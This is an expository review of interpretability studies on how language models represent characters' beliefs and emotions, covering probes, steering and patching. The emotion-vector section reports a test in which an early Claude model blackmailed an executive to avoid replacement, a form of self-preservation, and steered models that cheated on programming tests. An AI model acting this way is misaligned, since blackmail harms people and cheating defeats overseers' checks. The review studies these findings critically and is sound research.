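In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) searched the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, using stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement about the pitcher, without asking a question, and recorded every head's output at the last token. The combinations of story and statement give four cases.

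| Noor | Statement: the pitcher contains | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| does not see it | almond milk | yes | no |
| does not see it | oat milk | no | yes |

For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict the reader's view (the third column) and another to predict the character's view (the fourth). Probes on many heads could predict the reader's view, with accuracy as high as 97.8%. For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more accurate, reaching up to 78.3%.

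This design rules out one of the simplest shortcuts. A probe that detected only whether Noor saw the swap would get the fourth column right half the time, because she believes one of the two statements either way. But chance is not the only figure to compare 78.3% with. Suppose a head encodes just two separate facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true, each as 1 or 0. A linear probe computes

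score = *a* × *saw* + *b* × *true* + *c*

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The scores for the two rows where Noor believes the statement add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*. The scores for the two rows where she doesn't believe it add up to exactly the same amount. So the probe cannot make the first two positive and the other two negative, and it gets at most three rows right, or 75%. To do better, it needs a head that has already combined the two facts into something closer to Noor's belief.

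Zhu and colleagues tested their attention heads against 75%, and the ten best all scored above it, but only by about three points. The best head scored about as well when the character saw the change (80.7%) as when she did not (76.2%), whereas a probe that always failed on the same row would do much worse on one kind of story. This is some evidence that Mistral combines the two facts, but the evidence that it tracks what is true is far stronger.

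The researchers also trained probes to predict both views at once, and the best head reached 79.0%, where chance was 25%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each row of the table has its own combination of the two views. A four-way probe can therefore identify the row using only the two separate facts, even if the head hasn't computed what Noor believes.

### Steering Mistral and DeepSeek

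To test whether the model uses these directions, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of the most informative heads along them while the model answered questions about new stories:

new activation = activation + *α* × *σ* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction, *σ* is how much activations normally vary along it, and *α* sets the strength. They did the same with DeepSeek-7B-Chat, another small open model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. "Both" is the percentage of scenarios in which the model was right both when the character saw the change and when the character didn't.

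| Direction added | Mistral: saw / did not see / both | DeepSeek: saw / did not see / both |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| toward "the character believes it" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| away from "it is true" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| toward "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The direction that should matter most, toward "the character believes it", made almost no difference to Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal about what is true may have masked it. The combined direction in the last row doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs, from 33% to 66%. But this direction comes from the four-way probe, so it may represent little more than "did not see" together with "the statement is false".

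DeepSeek's results show why false-belief scores alone can mislead. The combined direction raised its false-belief score from 47% to 74%, but the model got both versions right in only 38% of scenarios, compared with 40% after a random push. The combined direction mostly made DeepSeek more likely to say that the character was wrong.

Mistral's improvement is larger, but part of it has little to do with belief. In at least five of the corrected answers that the researchers print, the unsteered model had already written the right belief next to the wrong letter. In one story, it chose the option for a projector being off, then wrote that Cheng believes the projector is ready to use. The steered model added "before the power outage" to its answer to the same story. The steering direction may therefore partly represent an earlier state of the world, which usually matches the false belief.

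The combined direction carries over to other material. Without any new training, it raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions in ToMi, an older benchmark about moved objects, from 63.8% to 71.0%. It left scores on general knowledge almost unchanged, so it did not make the model better or worse at everything.

### Twelve models and four changes of wording

Zhu and colleagues studied two models of the same size. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used the same stories on 12 Llama 2 and Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained their probes on the residual stream.

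Probes were again much more accurate for the reader's view than for the character's. Probes for the reader's view approached 100% accuracy, usually in the first layers, and reached 95% even in the smallest model. Probes for the character's view did poorly in early layers and improved in the middle ones. They reached about 80% in Llama 2 13B but only about 60% in Pythia 12B, which was trained on about a seventh as much text. Further training to follow instructions or chat raised accuracy substantially in the smaller models, by up to 29 points in Llama 2 7B, but made little difference in the 70B model.

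The researchers then changed the prompts in four ways:

- adding ten random tokens before the statement
- adding a second statement taken from another story
- specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story
- telling the model what the character believed at the start

Only the last of these helped. The other three generally lowered accuracy on the character's view, although the third was meant to remove an ambiguity. Accuracy on the reader's view stayed high, at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement. The fragility that Ullman found in models' answers therefore also appears in their activations, but mainly when the probe has to read someone else's beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes that the fragility extends to activations.

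The stories may partly explain the contrast. In most of the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the change spoils something, as when a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, flowers wilt overnight, or a little brother ruins a canvas. The statement that is true at the end usually contains the bad news, so a probe might predict the reader's view from the statement alone. That would explain why a model with 70 million parameters does so well and why random tokens do so little harm. It can't be the whole explanation, because there is a similar gap in ToMi, where somebody merely moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope. Training a probe on the statements without their stories would show how much of the 95% comes from the wording.

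### What a control task can rule out

A probe for Llama 2 70B has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Bortoletto and colleagues used two controls to check for this. When they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance. When they compressed the activations to far fewer dimensions, the probes usually kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the probes read structured representations of belief, not spurious correlations.

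The shuffled labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because no probe can beat chance on new examples with random labels, however much it memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks, instead gave each word a fixed random label, so the test could detect a probe powerful enough to memorise the words' labels and score well on new sentences. Compressing the activations is more useful because it makes it harder for the probe to memorise.

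Neither control rules out shortcuts in the stories, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to a shortcut as thoroughly as their link to a belief. A harder control would keep the logic of the table but change the subject, by training a probe to predict whether exactly one of two unrelated facts in a story is true. If this probe worked as well as the one for Noor's belief, the model would be combining facts in general, and there would be no reason to think the combination had anything to do with minds. A related control uses outdated photographs, which misrepresent the world without involving anyone's beliefs.

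The same limit applies to nonlinear probes. Zhu and colleagues found that a small neural network read beliefs more accurately than a linear probe. But a network can combine "did not see" and "is true" by itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already combined them.

### Steering to raise the score

Bortoletto and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers with a simpler method that needs no probe. They ran a model on many stories, each once with a desired completion and once with an undesired one. For each story, they subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and then they averaged the differences over all the stories. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model answered.

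The vector raised the share of scenarios in which Llama 2 13B-chat was right about both versions from 47% to 91%. Zhu and colleagues' method raised it only to 59%. The vector also raised the same model's score from 31% to 87% on a different and harder task, inferring what someone believes from what she does. Unlike DeepSeek, these models improved on both kinds of story, so they had not simply become more likely to say that the character was wrong.

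It is less clear whether the vector isolates taking another agent's perspective, as Bortoletto and colleagues suggest, or is a direction for answering this kind of question correctly. Both are possible because the desired completions are also the correct ones. Steering still improved the results when the researchers replaced the event in each story with one that changed nothing, such as a musician starting to play. They count this as evidence that the method does no harm, but it fits the second explanation, because no one in these stories has a false belief to track. Some models also seem to have had trouble with the format. Before steering, Llama 2 7B scored exactly 44% on all nine measures, which is hard to explain if its answers depended on the stories.

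Other researchers have used similar methods to look for ways to raise theory-of-mind scores. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) studies models that take in images or video and finds that linear probes on their attention heads can also separate different combinations of beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) looks for beliefs, desires and intentions in conversations where people negotiate or persuade each other. Intentions were harder to recover than beliefs or desires. Most of the information was in the first few layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rather than the middle ones, perhaps because people in a negotiation often say outright what they want, so the model has less to infer. This result is a reason not to assume that mental states are always represented in the same layer.

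### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

All of these models are small or old by now. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study by Anthropic of its own, much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is about emotions instead of beliefs.

They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream in each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is a difference:

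*v*(emotion) = average over its stories − average over all emotions

Finally, they removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, since these were likely to reflect something else.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded pleased. So the vector reflects the emotion that fits the situation, which may differ from what anyone in it feels.

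The vectors differ mainly in valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. This dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, an open model with no training as an assistant, and found a correlation of 0.72. But the raw vectors for Gemma's vocabulary, before the first layer, already gave 0.48. Emotion vectors that match people's ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model understands characters, since some of the match comes from the words alone. Arousal, or how intense an emotion is, depended much less on the vocabulary, but it matched people's ratings only in late layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

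### One set of directions for every speaker

Claude may need to represent the emotions of both the user and the Assistant, the character it plays. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, then computed four sets of vectors, one for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turn.

The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the speaker was the user or the Assistant. The vectors for the other party's emotion were also similar across the two roles, but they were nearly at right angles to the current speaker's vectors. The model therefore seems to distinguish emotions by whether they belong to the current speaker, rather than by whether they belong to the user or the Assistant. The researchers found much the same directions when they replaced the two names with "Person 1" and "Person 2" or presented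 the dialogue as a story.

They also looked for a direction that would show a character's lasting emotion at every word, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart in five kinds of dialogue, and its accuracy on new examples ranged from 39% to 83%, well above the 7% expected by chance. But the probe barely responded to a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little discernible emotion. They concluded that it had probably picked up quirks of the training dialogues.

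A transformer may not need to keep an emotion active throughout a text, because attention heads could retrieve it from earlier words. When a text described one person's emotion and later referred to that person as "her", the vector for that emotion became active again in the later layers.

This is the best evidence so far on whether a model represents itself and others with the same mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues provide little evidence on this, despite their paper's title, because they use "the model's own belief" to mean whether a statement is true in the story. For emotions, the model seems to use largely the same mechanisms, provided that "itself" means the Assistant. It apparently learned to represent characters' emotions from human writing and then reused the same directions for the character it plays. Hollowell found a similar arrangement in a model with no Assistant, which fits this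 account.

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a representation specific to the Assistant. Finding shared directions also doesn't establish that later parts of the network use them in the same way for every character. An emotion such as "desperate" can mean the same thing whoever feels it, but to represent Noor's belief, a model must also represent its content, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and keep that separate from what is actually in the pitcher.

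### Desperation and blackmail

The emotion vectors affect what Claude does. In one experiment, the researchers asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and rated the activities from its choices, much as chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely tracked that vector's earlier correlation with Claude's preferences (*r* = 0.85).

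In another experiment, the model played an assistant named Alex at a fictional company and read emails showing that it was about to be replaced. Other emails revealed that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5, used because the final version too often recognised the test, blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

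Steering with the vectors could also change the model's behavior without visible emotion in its text. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, increasing the "desperate" steering raised the rate of cheating from about 5% of runs at the lowest strength to about 70% at the highest. The printed example of a steered model cheating contains no clear signs of desperation.

These results complicate the distinction between representing agents and being one. The directions come from stories about other people, but changing these directions changes what the Assistant does. This is expected if the model produces the Assistant's behaviour the same way it continues a story about any character. The results still do not show that the model wants to avoid replacement. To show that, researchers would have to change the consequences of its actions.

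Steering with the "desperate" vector could have affected the blackmail result by making Kyle seem more desperate, and so easier to threaten, as well as by making Alex more desperate. The researchers steered the model throughout the scenario, and the vector is active even without steering when Kyle begs a colleague to keep his secret. Adding the vector only while the model writes Alex's reasoning would help to separate these effects.

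### When a readable belief counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating a representation inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They focus mainly on whether a model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts a belief needs no internal representation, which is close to Dennett's view. They look inside the model for a practical reason. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether a language model cares about money, and its behaviour is almost all text. However, researchers can inspect and change every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model trained only to predict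 text cannot track the truth. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce.

Their criteria need some adapting for a character's beliefs, because those beliefs may be false. Accuracy here means matching what the character should believe given what she has seen. Zhu and colleagues' best probe for the character's view, which scored 78.3%, is a useful test case.

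On accuracy it does moderately well. It clearly beats chance, but only just exceeds the 75% that two separate facts could provide.

Coherence requires the beliefs to be consistent with each other. If the probe labels "Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk" as true, it should not also label "Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk" as true. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the probe meets this requirement. If its errors on the two statements were independent, it would label both true or both false in about 34% of stories (2 × 0.783 × 0.217). Researchers could easily count how often this happens.

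Uniformity requires the same representation to work across different subjects. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes from the four-way probes. The heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi, and the directions in the two benchmarks were moderately similar. But both benchmarks consist of short stories about someone who misses a change, so a stronger test would include people who are mistaken because they were lied to or misread a label.

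The result is weakest on the criterion of use, because pushing Mistral's activations toward "the character believes it" did not make the model answer as if she believed it. By these criteria, the probe has found information related to a character's belief, but not yet a representation that the model relies on. The combined direction does better on use, but whether it represents a belief is less clear.

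### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The method may partly explain the failure to show that the model uses the information. Zhu and colleagues steered along the direction that their probe used for reading, which may be a poor choice for steering even when the model does use the information. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this on three open models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters.

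Suppose that an activation had only two entries, and that both were higher by 1, on average, for true statements than for false ones. Suppose also that, among statements with the same truth value, the first entry had a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the entries vary independently, the best linear probe divides each entry's average difference by its variance, which gives the direction (1/4, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4). The probe relies mostly on the second entry because it is less noisy. The direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones is (1, 1), but steering along the probe's direction would hardly change the first entry.

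Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

Here Δ*μ* is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. The direction is close to the best probe when *λ* is small and approaches the plain difference between the averages as *λ* grows. A stronger push has larger effects overall, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

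For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading was not the best for steering in any of the three models. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between average activations. Repeating the comparison at different depths gave the same pattern in 59 of 60 cases, though the exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the plain difference by 27% to 56%, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering used matched texts.

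This could also explain Zhu and colleagues' failure with the character's view, in addition to the reason they gave. It fits Bortoletto and colleagues' success with differences between averages too, although that comparison is less controlled because the two methods changed different parts of the network and their side effects were not matched. Sadeghi and Becker did not test characters' beliefs, and they calculated their directions from a formula, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained probes. Still, their result means that a probe's direction can fail to steer a model even if the model uses the information the probe reads.

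Activation patching doesn't require choosing a direction, because it copies a head's whole activation from one version of Noor's story into the other. Repeating this at different layers and words would also help show how the model arrives at a belief. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026) describes this process as a series of steps that retrieve information from earlier in the story.

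## Tracing how a model works out what a character believes

A probe can find information in a model's activations about what Noor believes, but it doesn't show how the model worked that out from the story. Prakash et al. tried to reconstruct the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They proposed a procedure the model might be following, predicted what interfering with each step would do, and tested the predictions with activation patching.

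### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Patching requires pairs of stories that differ in only one respect, and most existing tests can't be used to make them. In one BigToM story, for example, opening a gate releases floodwater, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. Prakash et al. therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of very simple stories in which they could change a character, an object, its contents or who sees what without affecting anything else.

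In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The correct answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is "beer". For the cup it is "unknown", because the story doesn't mention Bob seeing Carla fill it. Nobody can tell what is in the opaque containers by looking at them, whereas Sam could see into Ullman's transparent bag.

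The prompt gives the model a good deal of help by telling it that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that it should otherwise answer "unknown". Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time, and 92% when the stories also stated who could observe whom. Of the 15 models that Prakash et al. tried, only two others scored above 80% on both kinds of story, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% and 31%. The researchers ran their interventions on the three models that scored above 80% on both, using only stories that the model had answered correctly.

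### The binding lookback and the answer lookback

In the proposed procedure, the model starts by giving each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The ID depends on order rather than on the word itself, so Carla would be marked as the first character if the story began with her.

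The model then uses these IDs in what Prakash et al. call a lookback. One copy of an ID, the address, sits in the residual stream at an earlier word, together with the information to be retrieved, the payload. Another copy, the pointer, sits at a later word. The pointer supplies an attention head's query and the address supplies the key. If the two match, the head copies the payload to the later word.

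Two lookbacks answer the question about Bob and the bottle.

1. In the binding lookback, the model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer" while it reads the story, and stores them next to the ID of the beer. When it reads the question, it copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". The two pairs match, so the model fetches the ID stored with them, which means "first drink".
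2. In the answer lookback, "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the same ID at the word "beer", and the model fetches the word itself.

Prakash et al. explain this strategy by noting that the story comes before the question, so the model processes the facts before it has any information about which one the question will require. Labelling the facts and retrieving one later takes less work than preparing an answer to every possible question.

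### An answer that was wrong for both stories

One patching experiment separates the two lookbacks. The first run uses the story above with a question about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is "coffee". In the second run's story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with something else, so the right answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the final colon from the second run into the first.

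If those activations already contain the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the pointer "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Patching any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

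The researchers located the earlier steps in a similar way. The table shows the layers at which patching changed the answer as the procedure predicted.

| What the model holds | Where it holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of the characters and objects | at their names in the story | 20–34 |
| the same IDs, with the ID of the drink | at the drink | 33–38 |
| ID of the right drink | at the final colon | 34–52 |
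| the drink itself | at the final colon | after 56 |

The first row comes from a prediction that changing only the IDs of the characters and objects should not change the answer, because the model copies the changed IDs to both the address and the pointer, and the two still match. The answer should change only if the researchers also freeze the activations at the drinks, so that the pointer changes but the address does not. Both predictions held, which would be hard to explain if the model did not copy the IDs to two places.

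### When Bob can see Carla

So far neither character has seen what the other did. Prakash et al. then added sentences saying that Bob could observe Carla's actions but she could not observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, and Carla's belief about the bottle is still "unknown".

They propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to the words of the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model fetches information that lets it answer the question about Bob's beliefs.

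To test this, they took a story in which the character could not see the other character's actions and patched in activations from one in which she could. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges neither was enough, but patching both places together worked from layer 10 onwards. This is what we would expect if the model matches information held in the two places, since patching only one would leave them mismatched.

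It is less certain what the model fetches. When the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the patch lost much of its effect, and they speculate that the payload is Carla's ordering ID. But with only two characters, a simple signal that Bob knows about both containers might have much the same effect. The uncertainty matters because the visibility lookback is the only one of the three in which one character's view of another's actions affects the answer.

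### Larger casts and other stories

The larger Llama and the Qwen model gave the same pattern of results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also seemed to follow the procedure on BigToM, with the pointer to the answer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59. Prakash et al. call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment on BigToM. It is still important because many characters in BigToM hold mistaken beliefs. Characters in CausalToM can only be uninformed, since no one in its stories empties a container and refills it.

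The subspaces (sets of directions in the activations) that carried the information differed between the two sets of stories. The researchers had searched for small subspaces that would have the same effect as the whole vector. The model may therefore follow the same steps across different kinds of stories, even though the directions change. A monitor built to read the pointer in stories about restaurants might fail on stories about anything else.

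When the stories had three characters and three objects, all three models could still answer if no character saw another, and Qwen used the same two lookbacks. But none of the models could answer consistently when the stories described who could see whom.

The first two lookbacks are a form of entity binding, keeping track of which things in a text belong together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied entity binding in nine models, using sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by a question about who loves pie. Numbering the pairs by position worked well for the first and last pairs in a list of 20. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's answers, because the position information became imprecise and the model often chose a neighbouring pair.

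Models compensate by searching for the word in the question ("pie") and taking whatever goes with it, or by using a direct pointer to the answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined these two mechanisms with ordering IDs, their account had 95% agreement with the models' next-word predictions. Ordering IDs are therefore probably only part of how a model would follow a novel with a large cast.

Newer models may also work out a character's beliefs differently. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models struggle with a task that seems to require storing several bindings at a single token, but that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can do it.

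### A cup that is blue to Anna and red in fact

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied cases that give the model two competing answers about one object, which the restaurant stories never do. In a typical item, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is", where the answer is "blue", or "In fact the cup is", where the answer is "red".

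They designed the items with the behavioural disputes in mind, citing Ullman and Shapira. Both colours always appear in the text, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the only colour it has read. This precaution was necessary. On a harder question, about what one person thinks another believes, a three-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. Guessing between the two would have given 50%.

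Steele and colleagues also randomised the order of the clauses and reported accuracy separately for each order, which exposes a model that just repeats the last colour. Models without instruction training needed a few worked examples to answer reliably. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, because otherwise a model could have learned from them which clause to copy from.

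Before opening up any network, they checked which models could do the underlying task. They used items like this one:

"Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben."

Carol should think the cup is blue. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last. Pythia-2.8B relied on the last colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three models with about seven billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, solved the task in either order. Steele and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

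The boundary between three and seven billion parameters is rough. Only the Qwen family had a model on each side of it, and four worked examples brought a 3B model to 87% regardless of order. Similar help did not teach a 3B model to distinguish belief from reality when the text stated both.

### Distributed alignment search

Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where a model stores the colour. This form of activation patching learns which part of a vector to replace. The method comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

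Suppose a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and it is about to answer "blue". The researchers run it on a second item, in which the cup is red, and copy a small part of the activations from the red run into the blue run. They leave everything else alone. If the answer changes to "red", the copied part carried the colour. In symbols,

*h*(new) = *h*(blue) + *RR*ᵀ(*h*(red) − *h*(blue))

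Here each *h* is a vector of activations, and the columns of *R* are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying the difference by *RR*ᵀ keeps only the part that lies along those vectors.

For example, let the vectors have two entries and let *R* be the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If *h*(blue) is (5, 0) and *h*(red) is (0, 10), their components along *R* are 3 and 8. The difference is 5, so the formula adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the blue vector, which gives (8, 4). The new vector has the red run's component along *R* and is otherwise the same as the blue vector.

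The search starts with arbitrary directions and adjusts them, without changing the model, until the swap produces the other item's colour as often as possible. Steele and colleagues then tested the resulting directions on new items and compared them with random subspaces of the same size. For beliefs, eight directions out of the thousands available were enough to control the answer.

### The value slot

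A subspace trained on "Anna thinks the cup is" also changed the model's answer to "In fact the cup is", and vice versa. If the model stored "blue" with a mark saying that it was Anna's belief, a subspace trained to change her belief should leave the fact alone. The effect on the question the subspace wasn't trained on was 95% as large as on the one it was trained on in Qwen2.5-14B, and 89% as large in Mistral-7B. Steele and colleagues give 89 to 95% as their main range, though the average for OLMo-2-7B was slightly lower, at 87%. Using materials instead of colours made little difference.

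They conclude that the model has a value slot, which holds an attributed value without recording whose it is. The result held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, starting a quarter of the way through the network, well before the point where Llama retrieves its answer in the restaurant stories. If the two models retrieve answers at similar relative depths, the slot is less likely to hold just the word the model is about to produce, which would serve both questions equally well.

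The slot also seems to hold both beliefs the text states ("Anna believes the cup is blue") and beliefs the model has to infer from what the character saw. In models without instruction training, a subspace trained on one kind of belief controlled the other at 74 to 97% of full strength. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones at only 47%, although the subspace for inferred beliefs controlled stated ones at 89%.

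Only derived beliefs depend on what the character saw. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, the model's answer switched to the other colour in 99% of cases. Adding a clause about visibility after an asserted belief left the answer unchanged in 95 to 100% of cases. The 99% figure measures behaviour, because the researchers changed only the text. Any model that answers both versions correctly must switch, so the figure adds little to the competence check. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback like the one Prakash et al. found writes the derived belief into the slot, but they have not located that step.

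Another result helps explain why probes and interventions can disagree. A linear probe on the colour words, which supply the values, classified with perfect accuracy whether each colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. Yet the subspace that controlled the answer did not distinguish the two.

### The router

Since the slot is neutral, something else must determine which colour the model outputs. Steele and colleagues found it at the end of the question and call it the router.

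Their test uses a second text about a different object in a different colour, such as one about somebody who believes that a hat is green. The unfinished sentence about the cup is just "The cup is", which models usually complete with the true colour, red. The researchers copy a small subspace from the text about the hat into this sentence's last token. If the subspace carries a colour, the model should answer "green". If it carries an instruction to report the belief, the model should answer "blue", a colour that appears nowhere in the text about the hat.

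The model answered with the believed colour every time. A router trained for reality worked equally well in the other direction. The two routers were largely separate. Using the wrong one produced at most 28% of the right one's effect, below the 30% limit that Steele and colleagues had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo.

They then removed the routers from ordinary runs. Without the belief router, OLMo's accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero. Without the reality router, its accuracy on questions about reality fell from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

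A question about belief always differs in wording from a question about fact, so the router might only detect the word "thinks" or "believes". In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". This is evidence that it doesn't respond to just one word, though it could still respond to a family of verbs. One control also failed in Qwen. Copying the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unnatural activations from the second text.

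Two results hint at how such a system might handle beliefs about beliefs. For questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, one model used the same value slot as for simple questions about belief, while another used a separate router. Each result comes from a single model, so nobody yet knows whether one network combines the two.

### Directions that the model may not use

A search that can adjust its own directions may find a way to control the answer that has little to do with how the model normally produces it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that can transform activations in any way can match any network to any algorithm. They even obtained a perfect match with language models whose weights were still random, on a task those models could not do, because the search itself supplied the missing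 computation.

Steele and colleagues search only linear subspaces, for which this result does not hold. They also point to findings that the search was never trained to produce, such as the slot's effect on questions about reality. These findings and the tests on new items make an accidental fit unlikely.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises a different problem, which can arise even with a single direction. Suppose a layer has three entries, and the input *x* is either 1 or −1. The first entry copies *x*, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is always zero, although later layers would respond if it changed. The third also copies *x* and does the real work. The output is

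*y* = 2 × (second entry) + (third entry)

When *x* is 1, the entries are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When *x* is −1, they are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. Patching the first run with the second along the direction halfway between the first two entries adds (−1, −1, 0), so the entries become (0, −1, 1) and the output becomes −1. The patch worked by activating the second entry, which the model never otherwise uses, even though it looks like a complete success.

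Removing the routers is meant to deal with this, since Steele and colleagues take it as evidence that the model uses them in ordinary runs, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. In the example, removing the component along the misleading direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which makes the output zero. The output is also zero when *x* is −1. Removal therefore destroys the behaviour even though the model normally produces it through a different direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses a better check, which is to discard the part of the direction that nothing later reads and patch along what remains. In the example, only the second entry remains, and it is the same in both runs, so the patch has no effect and the illusion is revealed.

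In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that this is a serious problem in practice. They object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, and they blame the reported cases on how the critics trained and evaluated their subspaces. The illusion problem is much less of a threat to Prakash et al., who got their main results by patching whole vectors as well as subspaces, because copying a whole vector does not require a search for the right directions.

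### Whether the procedure amounts to theory of mind

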